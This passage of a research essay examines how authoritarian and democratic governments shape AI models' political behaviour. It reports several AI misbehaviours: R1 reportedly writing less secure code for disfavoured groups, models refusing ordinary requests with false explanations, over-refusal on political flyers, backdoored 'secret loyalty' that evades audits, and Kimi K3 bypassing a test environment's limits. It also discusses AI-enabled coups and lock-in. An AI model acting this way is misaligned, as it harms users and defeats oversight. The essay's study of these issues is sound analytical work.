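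| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 percent | 96 percent |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 percent | 96 percent |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 percent | 81 percent |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 percent | 79 percent |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 percent | 78 percent |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 percent | 71 percent |

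To combine such scores, CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. The probability that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. A lag of eight months is therefore substantial.

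Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is probably a stronger model. Moonshot considers it comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But it scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall gap in October at only about 3 percent. A gap can look that small when most good models score close to full marks on the tests.

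The forecast that censorship would cripple Chinese models was wrong. China's rules on training data and answers became more detailed between 2023 and 2025, yet its models still came within months of the leading models. Toner, Xiao and Ding did acknowledge that Chinese AI might "turn a corner". The milder claim that censorship slows development could still be right.

### Why the gap doesn't measure censorship

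American and Chinese developers also differ in their chips, money and staff. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to computing power overseas. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months and also blamed chips and the crackdown on distillation.

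Distillation complicates the comparison by narrowing the gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, distillation may hide some of the capability lost to censorship by restoring what a developer filtered out of its own data. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own computing power, talent and data from what they get from the United States.

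Suppose that worse chips set Chinese developers back six months, smaller budgets set them back another four, and distillation lets them make up five. They would then be five months behind, so if the actual lag is seven months, censorship could account for the other two. But if distillation lets them make up only three months, chips and budgets explain the whole lag and censorship adds nothing to it. Nobody knows these quantities accurately enough to choose between the two cases.

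In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on puzzles, hacking and a difficult programming task, where political knowledge is of little use. This is weak evidence that censorship is a less likely explanation for the low scores than computing power or training methods. But CAISI didn't test history, law or social science, where censorship should do the most damage.

To measure any loss of capability directly, researchers would train the same model twice, with and without the political filtering and training, and give both versions the same ordinary tests. Doing this from the start of pre-training would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to train a copy of a finished model to refuse political questions, then compare it with the original. *R1dacted* describes the first of these two steps, in which a small Qwen model learned to censor from a few dozen examples.

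Another possible test is to adjust a model's internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* strengthened and weakened the feature linked to Chinese government positions in R1 and Qwen3, then had another AI model grade the answers to 30 political questions. Researchers could give the models mathematics and programming tests at the same settings. Changing any feature can make a model worse, so they would also need to adjust an unrelated feature by the same amount for comparison.

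### Why the cost may be small

Roach was right that language models need a lot of text, but political text is a small part of their training data. As a rough rule, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is proportional to *D*^−0.3, where *D* is the amount of training text. If a filter removed a random 2 percent of the text, this part of the error would rise by about 0.6 percent. An imprecise filter that removed 20 percent would raise it by only about 7 percent.

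A political filter removes a large share of the writing on Chinese history and politics but almost none of the writing on chemistry. The model's average error would hardly change, while its knowledge of some subjects could become much worse.

Chinese developers can also make up for gaps in Chinese text with foreign text. *The Sino-American tech race*, a magazine article, reports that Baidu trained Ernie on a lot of English material. It also cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 performed remarkably well in Chinese despite being trained on little Chinese text, and treats this as a reason to doubt that the data shortage would last.

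The problem of blunt controls has also turned out to be less serious. Developers can add political refusals after a model has acquired most of its abilities, and the resulting changes can be quite narrow. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found, for instance, that R1's answers about American politics were close to those of other models. For *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put open-ended questions to four Chinese models in early 2024 and noticed a trade-off between political control and good answers, but also concluded that China had found a "functional balance". When asked to criticise China's policy on semiconductors, all four models raised every point that GPT-4 did, including market distortion and a lack of domestic innovation.

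Research and non-public uses are also exempt from the Interim Measures. Marianne Lu, then a student at Stanford, stressed this in the South China Morning Post article *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu argued that public chatbots are only one use of language models, and that most of the economic and military benefits will come from other uses. Lu's example was a mining model, built by Huawei with Shandong Energy, that checks camera feeds for faults and helps prevent rock bursts. Such a model is unlikely to produce output the Party would object to.

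The exemption helps a company less if its industrial products use the same base model as its public chatbot, because any damage to that model also affects the industrial products.

### The costs that do appear

Political control deprives users of some harmless answers. Yu asked the models to imagine Donald Trump's speech about China on his first day in office in 2025, and several refused. Censorship may not explain all of these refusals, because a version of Alibaba's Qianwen on a foreign website refused while the version on a Chinese platform wrote the speech. But when Yu asked whether China has the rule of law, the Chinese version followed the official line and became incoherent, with phrases such as "the rule of Frosty" and a stray Chinese term meaning "tomato trade". The false biography of Liu Xiaobo that Pan and Xu reported is a more serious failure, because a reader might believe it.

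Companies also spend money and staff time on compliance. Yu found in DeepSeek's technical report that the company had twenty people writing safety tests in many categories. Much of this work is the same for small and large companies, since both need question banks, a keyword library and staff to check the data. A start-up with 20 employees would find that far harder than Alibaba would. Waiting months for approval is probably also more dangerous for a company with little money.

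There is little direct evidence of how much the rules hurt small companies. Employees of Chinese technology companies told Lu that they didn't find the rules particularly onerous, and many companies outsource compliance to firms that already censor social media for them. A start-up can also build on another company's filed model and follow the simpler registration procedure. Gul describes dozens of strong Chinese developers, so the rules haven't limited the industry to a few large companies. But Toner, Xiao and Ding reported in 2023 that many start-ups were choosing to base themselves abroad, partly to escape Chinese regulation, and those companies don't appear in China's filing figures.

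The state's own censorship software probably works less well too, because repression leaves it few subversive posts to learn from. Foreign posts only partly fill the gap, according to a March 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment, because people on Weibo use coded language that rarely appears on Western platforms. In academic simulations, adding foreign data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data.

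### Insecure code for sensitive groups

The most surprising reported loss of capability is in programming. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a test that gave 50 programming tasks to R1, such as building a web page or querying a database. CrowdStrike paired each task with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, including one with no details, and submitted each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. It ran the published weights itself, so DeepSeek's filters could not have affected the results.

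Another AI model scored each program from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the programs, and the AI judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying the vulnerable ones.

When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike called this rise of about eight percentage points an increase of almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, also made the code significantly less secure.

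R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then answered only that it couldn't help.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate the groups' names with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

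The evidence for insecure code is weaker than the evidence for refusals. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most extreme results, since it gave an exact rate for Tibetan industrial systems but not for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The numbers support this suspicion. Each description produced 250 programs. If the baseline also comes from 250, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, even if every program counts as independent, which puts the Tibetan result about 2.2 standard errors above the baseline. With 120 descriptions to compare, one or two differences that large should occur by chance. CrowdStrike's broader claim about Uyghurs, Tibet and Falun Gong could be much stronger, because results from many descriptions can be combined, but the company didn't publish the combined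 rates.

The insecure code may also have a cause other than political training. In earlier CrowdStrike tests, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. R1 may write worse code for any group its training text describes as dangerous. CrowdStrike also found that a smaller model trained on R1's output was often even more biased. *R1dacted* found that smaller models trained this way hardly censored anything, so the insecure code doesn't seem to depend on trained refusals.

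An attempt to reproduce the result failed. In gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two of CrowdStrike's triggers made no noticeable difference, and neither did even a long prompt about a company promoting Falun Gong ideology. But the attempt used only 20 tasks with five answers each, too few to detect an eight-point difference reliably. The judge also rated about 85 percent of the programs written without a trigger as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that share. gersonkroiz cautioned that CrowdStrike had omitted many details and that the people repeating the test had no background in security.

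It is therefore fairly certain that R1 often refuses to write ordinary code for Falun Gong, but uncertain whether it writes less secure code for groups the Chinese government dislikes. If it does, the security flaws are more worrying than the refusals, because a customer can see a refusal but may not notice a missing password check.

### Whether rulers have to choose

Rulers seem able to impose political control without making their AI much less capable. China has imposed a good deal of control, and its models are still only months behind the leading models, although they might be somewhat closer without it. Customers abroad also seem willing to accept the censorship. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

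How much capability a model loses depends on what the rulers want. Training it to refuse a few hundred subjects or to describe the Party favourably does little harm. Thoroughly removing foreign political writing from pre-training data would do more, because the model would know less about history and current affairs. A ban on all foreign text would probably make the model much less capable, which may be why Chinese regulators have not imposed one.

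If political control makes models only slightly less capable, it is easier to believe that rulers will put control first, since they give up little by doing so. China's behaviour so far would then also be weak evidence of how much progress rulers would sacrifice. When China relaxed its draft rules in 2023, it kept political demands that developers could meet fairly easily.

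## Other authoritarian states, and democracies that also set political terms

China has leading AI companies and a censorship bureaucracy that was supervising internet companies long before chatbots, so its government is the most likely to shape AI to serve its own interests. Other authoritarian governments have less capacity to do so. Russia trains its own chatbots but lags well behind, and the Gulf monarchies fund their own models while also buying American technology. Vietnam and Iran rely mostly on blocking foreign services or pressuring the companies that run them.

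### Russia's test of values

In July 2026 Russia's parliament passed a law on large AI models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. The law creates two privileged categories, according to the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026). A Russian company must build a "sovereign" model entirely by itself, while a "national" model may include openly licensed foreign components. Both kinds must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. They must also comply with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". President Vladimir Putin signed the law later that month, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

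The law works mainly through government purchasing. From March 2027, the government can list cases where only sovereign or national models are allowed, probably starting with state information systems. The law doesn't ban other models outright, including foreign ones. The business radio station BFM.ru reported in *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) that the values test would be voluntary, but that passing it would give a developer access to state support and government contracts. Much of this is industrial policy. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the categories were meant to "mark" Russian AI so that the state could promote it (Interfax, *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

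An earlier version of the law, drafted in March, also required developers to build sovereign and national models on data from Russian sources, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). By June the ministry had dropped this requirement, Meduza (2026) reported. It probably did so because the rule would have left the state with hardly any models to approve, since almost all of Russia's major models are based on foreign ones, as bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) points out. The ministry kept its control over how models behave, which is much easier to impose.

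A 2022 presidential decree lists the traditional values, which include patriotism and service to the fatherland, but also mercy, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The Association of European Businesses objected to writing such concepts into AI law, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Most of these values would do little to keep Putin in power. The requirement to comply with Russian legislation is probably more political, because since March 2022 Russian criminal law has punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. A model that describes Russian troops killing civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, could fail for that reason alone.

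The ministry published draft rules for the test in November 2026 as part of a package it prepared with industry, according to CNews (2026) in *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России*. In August, Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, had joined a ministry meeting on possible testing methods, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported in *"Яндекс" сообщил о подготовке концепции проверки ИИ на духовные ценности*.

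According to the independent television channel TV Rain (2026), in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям*, the test would require a developer to disclose its model's architecture and size and to give a state research institute, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, unlimited access to the model's programming interface. The institute would compare the model's answers to test questions with reference answers, partly using other AI models as judges. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

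In China, companies write and mark most of their own tests, and the regulator keeps its questions secret. The Russian draft would have a state institute mark the tests, but it provides for publishing the questions and updating them at most once a year. Developers could then train their models to pass the published questions. Outsiders could count how many questions concern the war and how many concern family life, which would make the test's purpose fairly clear.

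Putin has argued that a model trained on "alien values" passes them on to users without their noticing, and that Russia must therefore control how its own models behave. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) traces this idea to Russian military writing, which has treated the formation of values as a security battlefield since at least 2014. This is good evidence that the leadership thinks chatbots can weaken its control. Putin describes the threat as foreign influence rather than domestic opposition, but the Kremlin seldom separates the two and officially labels many domestic critics "foreign agents".

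### What Russian chatbots do

Russian chatbots were avoiding politics well before the law. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Putin's human rights council, complained publicly that Yandex's assistant Alice and a rival called Marusia wouldn't discuss Bucha or the legal status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, while ChatGPT would. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Yandex's head of AI development hinted in reply that a wrong answer could lead to prosecution. This was delegated censorship without any rules on AI, since ordinary criminal law and the company's fear of prosecution were enough to produce refusals that at least one official found excessive.

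*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured such refusals across 14 models. It used 156,486 replies to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Only 3.3 percent of the replies were refusals. Yandex's model and GigaChat, from the state bank Sber, refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Many of their refusals were identical, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's answer.

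Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, showed a similar pattern, refusing most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. A company can therefore be most cautious about its own country's politicians even when it has no authoritarian government to fear, so the Russian pattern alone doesn't prove state control. The fear of prosecution that Yandex's manager described is better evidence of that.

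Alice may since have moved from refusing to answer to repeating the official account. Samokhodskyi, a Ukrainian researcher who founded the Policy Genome project, reports that Alice, when asked in Russian, said that Ukraine, backed by the West, had started the war and that the Bucha massacre was staged. The project audited Western, Russian and Chinese chatbots and found that the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda, according to Euronews (2026). Samokhodskyi's account is an opinion article, and his country is at war with Russia, but a change from refusal to advocacy would resemble what Yang and colleagues found in successive Qwen models.

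GigaChat's published weights seem much less political. A LessWrong user, iva, put 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia to GigaChat 3 and 21 that are sensitive in China to Qwen3. GigaChat gave three pro-Russian answers in Russian and none in English, while Qwen gave 19 pro-Party answers in each language. This was a quick check, and another AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It also fits the evidence that Russian companies have relied more on filters than on training.

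If so, Russia is a partial counterexample to the premise that filters are not enough. The new test might not change this, because a developer might pass it without changing its model. TV Rain mentions only access to the programming interface, which can include a filter. Chinese companies, by contrast, must give officials some accounts without added moderation.

### Governments that block, buy or apply pressure

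Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law banned online propaganda against the state and required services to remove it within 24 hours of an official request. A general AI law passed in December 2025 classifies systems by risk. Vietnamese companies have built models for their own language, such as VinAI's PhoGPT, but foreign chatbots are widely available. The government's main power over foreign chatbot companies is that it can shut them out of the market, and they can satisfy the government by filtering answers for Vietnamese users.

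Iran has even less influence over the leading developers, because American sanctions already keep companies such as OpenAI from serving the country. In March 2025, officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform designed to keep working if Iran was cut off from the global internet. The authorities imposed such a shutdown during the protests of January 2026. Their willingness to disconnect a whole economy shows that they value control above progress, but they don't need to shape foreign models that Iranians can't reach.

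The Gulf monarchies are closer to China in that their states own or finance the main developers. Abu Dhabi's government research institute makes the Falcon models, and the Saudi state company Humain offers a chatbot based on a model called ALLaM. Humain advertises the chatbot's knowledge of Islamic culture and values, which many Saudis would want under any government. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both imprison people for criticising their rulers online, so developers there have reason to be cautious. But independent political audits of these models are rare, and there is much better evidence that the rulers have power over developers than that they use it to shape the models' political answers.

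Governments can also pressure foreign companies over individual answers. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some output from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Blocking is crude, but a company that wants to stay in the market may respond by changing the model.

| Country | Main means of control | Premises it supports | What remains doubtful |
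|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Criminal law, and a values test tied to state contracts | Rulers fear what chatbots tell people, and have power over developers | Whether filters would be enough |
| Vietnam | Removal orders and access to the market | Rulers depend on controlling information | Whether they can influence training abroad |
| Iran | Blocking and internet shutdowns | Rulers value control above progress | Whether they need to shape models at all |
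| Gulf monarchies | State ownership of developers | Rulers have power over developers | Whether they use it to shape political answers |

China is stronger evidence for the whole argument than any of these countries. Many authoritarian governments have a motive to restrict AI to protect their rule, but few can control how a leading model is trained. That could change if they can buy suitable models. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that Russia wants to export its system of state-controlled models.

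### Foreign laws and American models

Authoritarian laws may also affect models made by developers who aren't subject to them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested for this in March 2026. Its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, researchers asked ten commercial models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as the head of government or the ruling party. They made each request five times, in English, from an address in Australia, with the hosting companies' optional safety filters switched off.

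On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer ones. The averages conceal very large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, freer countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 percent | 24 percent |
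| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 percent | 30 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 percent | 30 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 percent | 35 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 percent | 59 percent |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Some of its refusals included the false explanation that it didn't produce such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro refused one request on the ground that it couldn't criticise the king of Thailand or break lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarch a crime, although no such law applied to the Australian user.

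Thailand's law stops Thais from publishing criticism of the king, so an American model has less of it to learn from. Foreign newspapers report the resulting prison sentences, so the model also learns that such criticism is dangerous. If its developer trains it to protect users from harm, it may then refuse to write any. Honest reporting about repression could therefore have the same effect as censored text. Developers might also restrict answers deliberately to protect their business in a country. The board couldn't tell which of these had affected a model's answers, and the model's own explanation is poor evidence.

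Concern for users' safety also seems to play a part. Researchers asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When models answered that there weren't any, 57 percent of their rationales mentioned risk if the country was restrictive, compared with 12 percent for the freer countries. But this caution doesn't benefit a dissident in Brisbane who wants a flyer about Saudi Arabia. Suzor, a member of the board, concludes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models restrict everyone's expression by reflecting repressive countries' limits on speech.

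That conclusion is slightly too simple, because refusals don't follow the law closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other freer countries, although Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its leaders. The models may have learned that some subjects are controversial, regardless of the law. The size of the overall effect is also uncertain, because the sample includes only ten places. After allowing for differences between models, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.

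Developers can avoid the problem, though. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive countries, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The same foreign laws applied to both models, so the gap must come from how Google built or trained them. The board asked everything in English, so this influence differs from the slant that Waight and colleagues found across 37 countries, which depended on the language of the question.

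### The American order on "woke" AI

Democratic governments also set political terms for AI. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means it should not favour "ideological dogmas". The order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion, policies that Trump opposes. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

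The order does not apply to the private market, and government suppliers can comply largely by disclosing how they steer their models. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued detailed instructions to agencies in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable use policy. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

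This is quite similar in form to Russia's law. Both governments use vague terms and use their buying power to promote particular values in models, and neither requires every developer to take part. A purchasing rule could still influence what the public reads, because a company that sells one model to everyone might adjust it for all its customers to keep its government contracts.

The order also does badly when judged by whether a successor government would keep it, because a Democratic president would probably drop the language about diversity at once. This suggests that the language serves the governing party's politics and not a shared public interest. But serving a party's politics is different from keeping it in power, and the order doesn't forbid models from criticising Trump, describing his scandals or helping to organise a protest.

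Other American officials have come closer to that. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He was trying to use his legal powers against an unflattering opinion of the president. Courts can stop such attempts. In 2024 a federal judge blocked Bailey's investigation of Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

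### European content law

European law restricts more speech than American law does. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal content and the largest ones to reduce risks to elections and public debate. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other European and national laws. France, for example, makes Holocaust denial a crime, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors began investigating Grok outputs claiming that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Germany punishes insults against politicians more severely than insults against ordinary people.

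The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these to include negative effects on "society as a whole", which could cover almost anything. The European code of practice for developers narrows this to four main risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation, the only one that comes close to covering political speech.

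After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union also banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting. RT's French branch challenged the ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022.

At least one European developer filters training data by political viewpoint. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of an open model for European languages removed Russian state propaganda using website blocklists and topic filters. They argue that Russian-language text on those topics mostly repeats the government's view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. They also cite an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian propaganda network in about a third of their answers. The audit's questions were specifically about those claims, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

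A censor would use the same technique, and a careless filter could remove sincere Russian opinion along with propaganda. However, the developer itself chose the policy and published it. Anyone who disagrees can train a different model, and the filter doesn't protect the government its makers live under.

### A difference of degree or of kind

| | China | Russia's 2026 law | The American order | European law |
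|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Services offered to the mainland public | Developers that want sovereign or national status | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Online platforms and developers of general-purpose models |
| What is forbidden | 31 risks, including subversion and harm to the national image | Conflict with Russian law or traditional values | Undisclosed partisan judgements, with diversity policies as the main example | Content that other laws make illegal, and failure to reduce serious risks |
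| Can courts review it? | They can review penalties but not strike down the rules, and the Party leads the courts | Formally, but judges seldom defy the Kremlin on politics | Yes, including on constitutional grounds | Yes, in national and European courts |
| Is criticism of the government protected? | Not in practice | Not on subjects such as the war | Yes, by the First Amendment | Yes, with some limits, such as laws on insult |

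People who think the difference is one of degree can point to much in this table. All four systems use broad terms that give companies a reason to be more cautious than the law requires. A developer may not wait years for a court to decide what "ideological neutrality" means. Democratic governments have also banned foreign state media and threatened companies over opinions in a chatbot's answers. On this view, a country's position depends on how much its government restricts and how well its courts work, and a democracy can become more authoritarian without crossing an obvious boundary.

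The opposing view is that protecting rulers from criticism is different in kind from restricting hate speech or choosing what a government buys. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were extra cautious about domestic politics, which supports this view because a regime mainly fears threats from its own population.

The Oversight Board's results support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Trump, the leader with the most power over their developers. The version of Claude tested dates from September 2025, two months after the order on "woke" AI. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, offered an opinion on China's leaders and institutions 60 times, and every one was favourable. American developers may still be too cautious about foreign autocrats.

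The evidence therefore suggests that authoritarian and democratic rules protect different kinds of things, although their methods differ only in degree. Democratic governments can also set political terms for AI and prefer their own party's values. Authoritarian rule matters because it removes the courts, opposition parties and independent press that stop those terms from becoming a ban on criticising the people in power. The American order would come much closer to China's rules if an agency cancelled a contract because a model had criticised the president, and the courts let the decision stand.

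## How far the evidence reaches to more powerful AI

Most political tests of AI models measure what a chatbot writes in answer to questions. AI agents can also search files, write programs and send messages, and armies are starting to use AI to identify targets and plan operations. Systems like these could help or harm a ruler much more than a chatbot can.

The evidence is about chatbots, and extending it to more powerful AI is an inference. Rulers already control what models say because they want to stay in power. More capable AI could do work for which they now need officials, police and soldiers, so they would probably want it to be loyal to them in what it does, and would use their power over developers to get that loyalty.

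### Why a ruler would want loyal AI

The best support for this prediction comes from the history of uprisings rather than censorship. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead troops into Beijing against the protesters. Other commanders obeyed, and a court martial sent Xu to prison. In Romania that December the army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed within days.

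In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue, as Amodei does, that AI could remove this check on power, and extend the argument to established democracies. Leaders might openly deploy systems that obey them personally, someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, or a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself.

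AI might also make a regime's values permanent. Rulers die, and their successors often change course. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an advanced AI system could avoid such changes, because its operators could copy it exactly, store it securely and check later versions against the original. If such systems also did the policing, a regime could pursue the same goals for an extremely long time. This would probably require that no foreign rival was strong enough to interfere, and every government now has such a rival.

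These arguments apply to almost any ruler, so evidence that a ruler censors chatbots adds little to them. Suppose that 90 percent of rulers who want personally loyal AI censor chatbots, and that 60 percent of other rulers do. Learning that a ruler censors chatbots would then multiply the odds that he or she wants loyal AI by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). The percentages are invented, but the ratio will be small whenever rulers have other good reasons to censor.

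Wanting loyal AI is also different from getting it. Anyone who predicts from today's censorship that future systems will serve the regime has to assume that:

1. Rules for public services will extend to military and internal systems.
2. Control over what models say will carry over to what they do.
3. Developers can train loyalty reliably.
4. The regime has a single, stable set of aims for a model to serve.

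If each of these had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent (0.7⁴).

### Military and internal systems

The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so an army or a ministry could use a model that no censor had approved. That model could still carry political training from a shared base model, since Liu and colleagues found extra caution about Chinese politics even among open-weight models. The Chinese army answers to the Party rather than the state, so its leaders could demand political reliability without the internet regulator.

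However, a military has strong reasons to avoid a censored model. An analyst who asks how people in Taiwan would react to a blockade needs an accurate answer, and the official account would be dangerously misleading. In an April 2026 editorial summarised by Trivium China (2026), China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had been used for intelligence analysis, decision support, target recognition and combat in the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. Political slant would make a system worse at most of these jobs.

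Chinese military researchers have also used models developed outside Chinese censorship. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. The Chinese state will therefore quite likely want military AI to be obedient, but is much less likely to want it censored like a public chatbot.

### From refusing to acting

Political restrictions already affect practical help as well as answers. Chinese models refuse some requests to help organise a rally in Beijing that they would accept for one in Washington. The restrictions can also stop an agent partway through a task. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent called Quinn, running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, was given harmless tasks on sensitive subjects, including a headline about the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The paper reports that the provider's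 service repeatedly cut off the response with "unknown error", so the tasks failed without an explanation.

This kind of failure could be a serious problem for a business, which might spend days looking for a bug. But Quinn did nothing on Beijing's behalf. Refusing only requires a system to recognise a forbidden subject, whereas serving the regime on its own initiative would require it to notice an opportunity, work out what the authorities would want and act against its user's interests. There is no good public evidence that Chinese agents do this.

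Researchers could test an agent for political bias by giving it job applications that were identical except for a petition the applicant had signed, which would be about Hong Kong's elections in one version and river pollution in the other. If the agent shortlisted about half the applicants, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 applications of each kind to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in shortlisting rates.

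China's first rules for agents are some evidence against the idea that regulators want agents that secretly work for the state. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other authorities issued guidelines that require developers to better detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines also state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. An agent that secretly worked for the state would break that rule, although a government could exempt itself.

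### Whether developers can train loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made small test models favour one politician, though imperfectly. Outside testers missed the bias when they didn't know which politician to look for.

Chinese developers' record with censorship is less encouraging for a ruler. *R1dacted* describes getting past nearly all of the censorship trained into R1, and Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. Developers also struggle to control what capable agents do. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3 bypassed the limits of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

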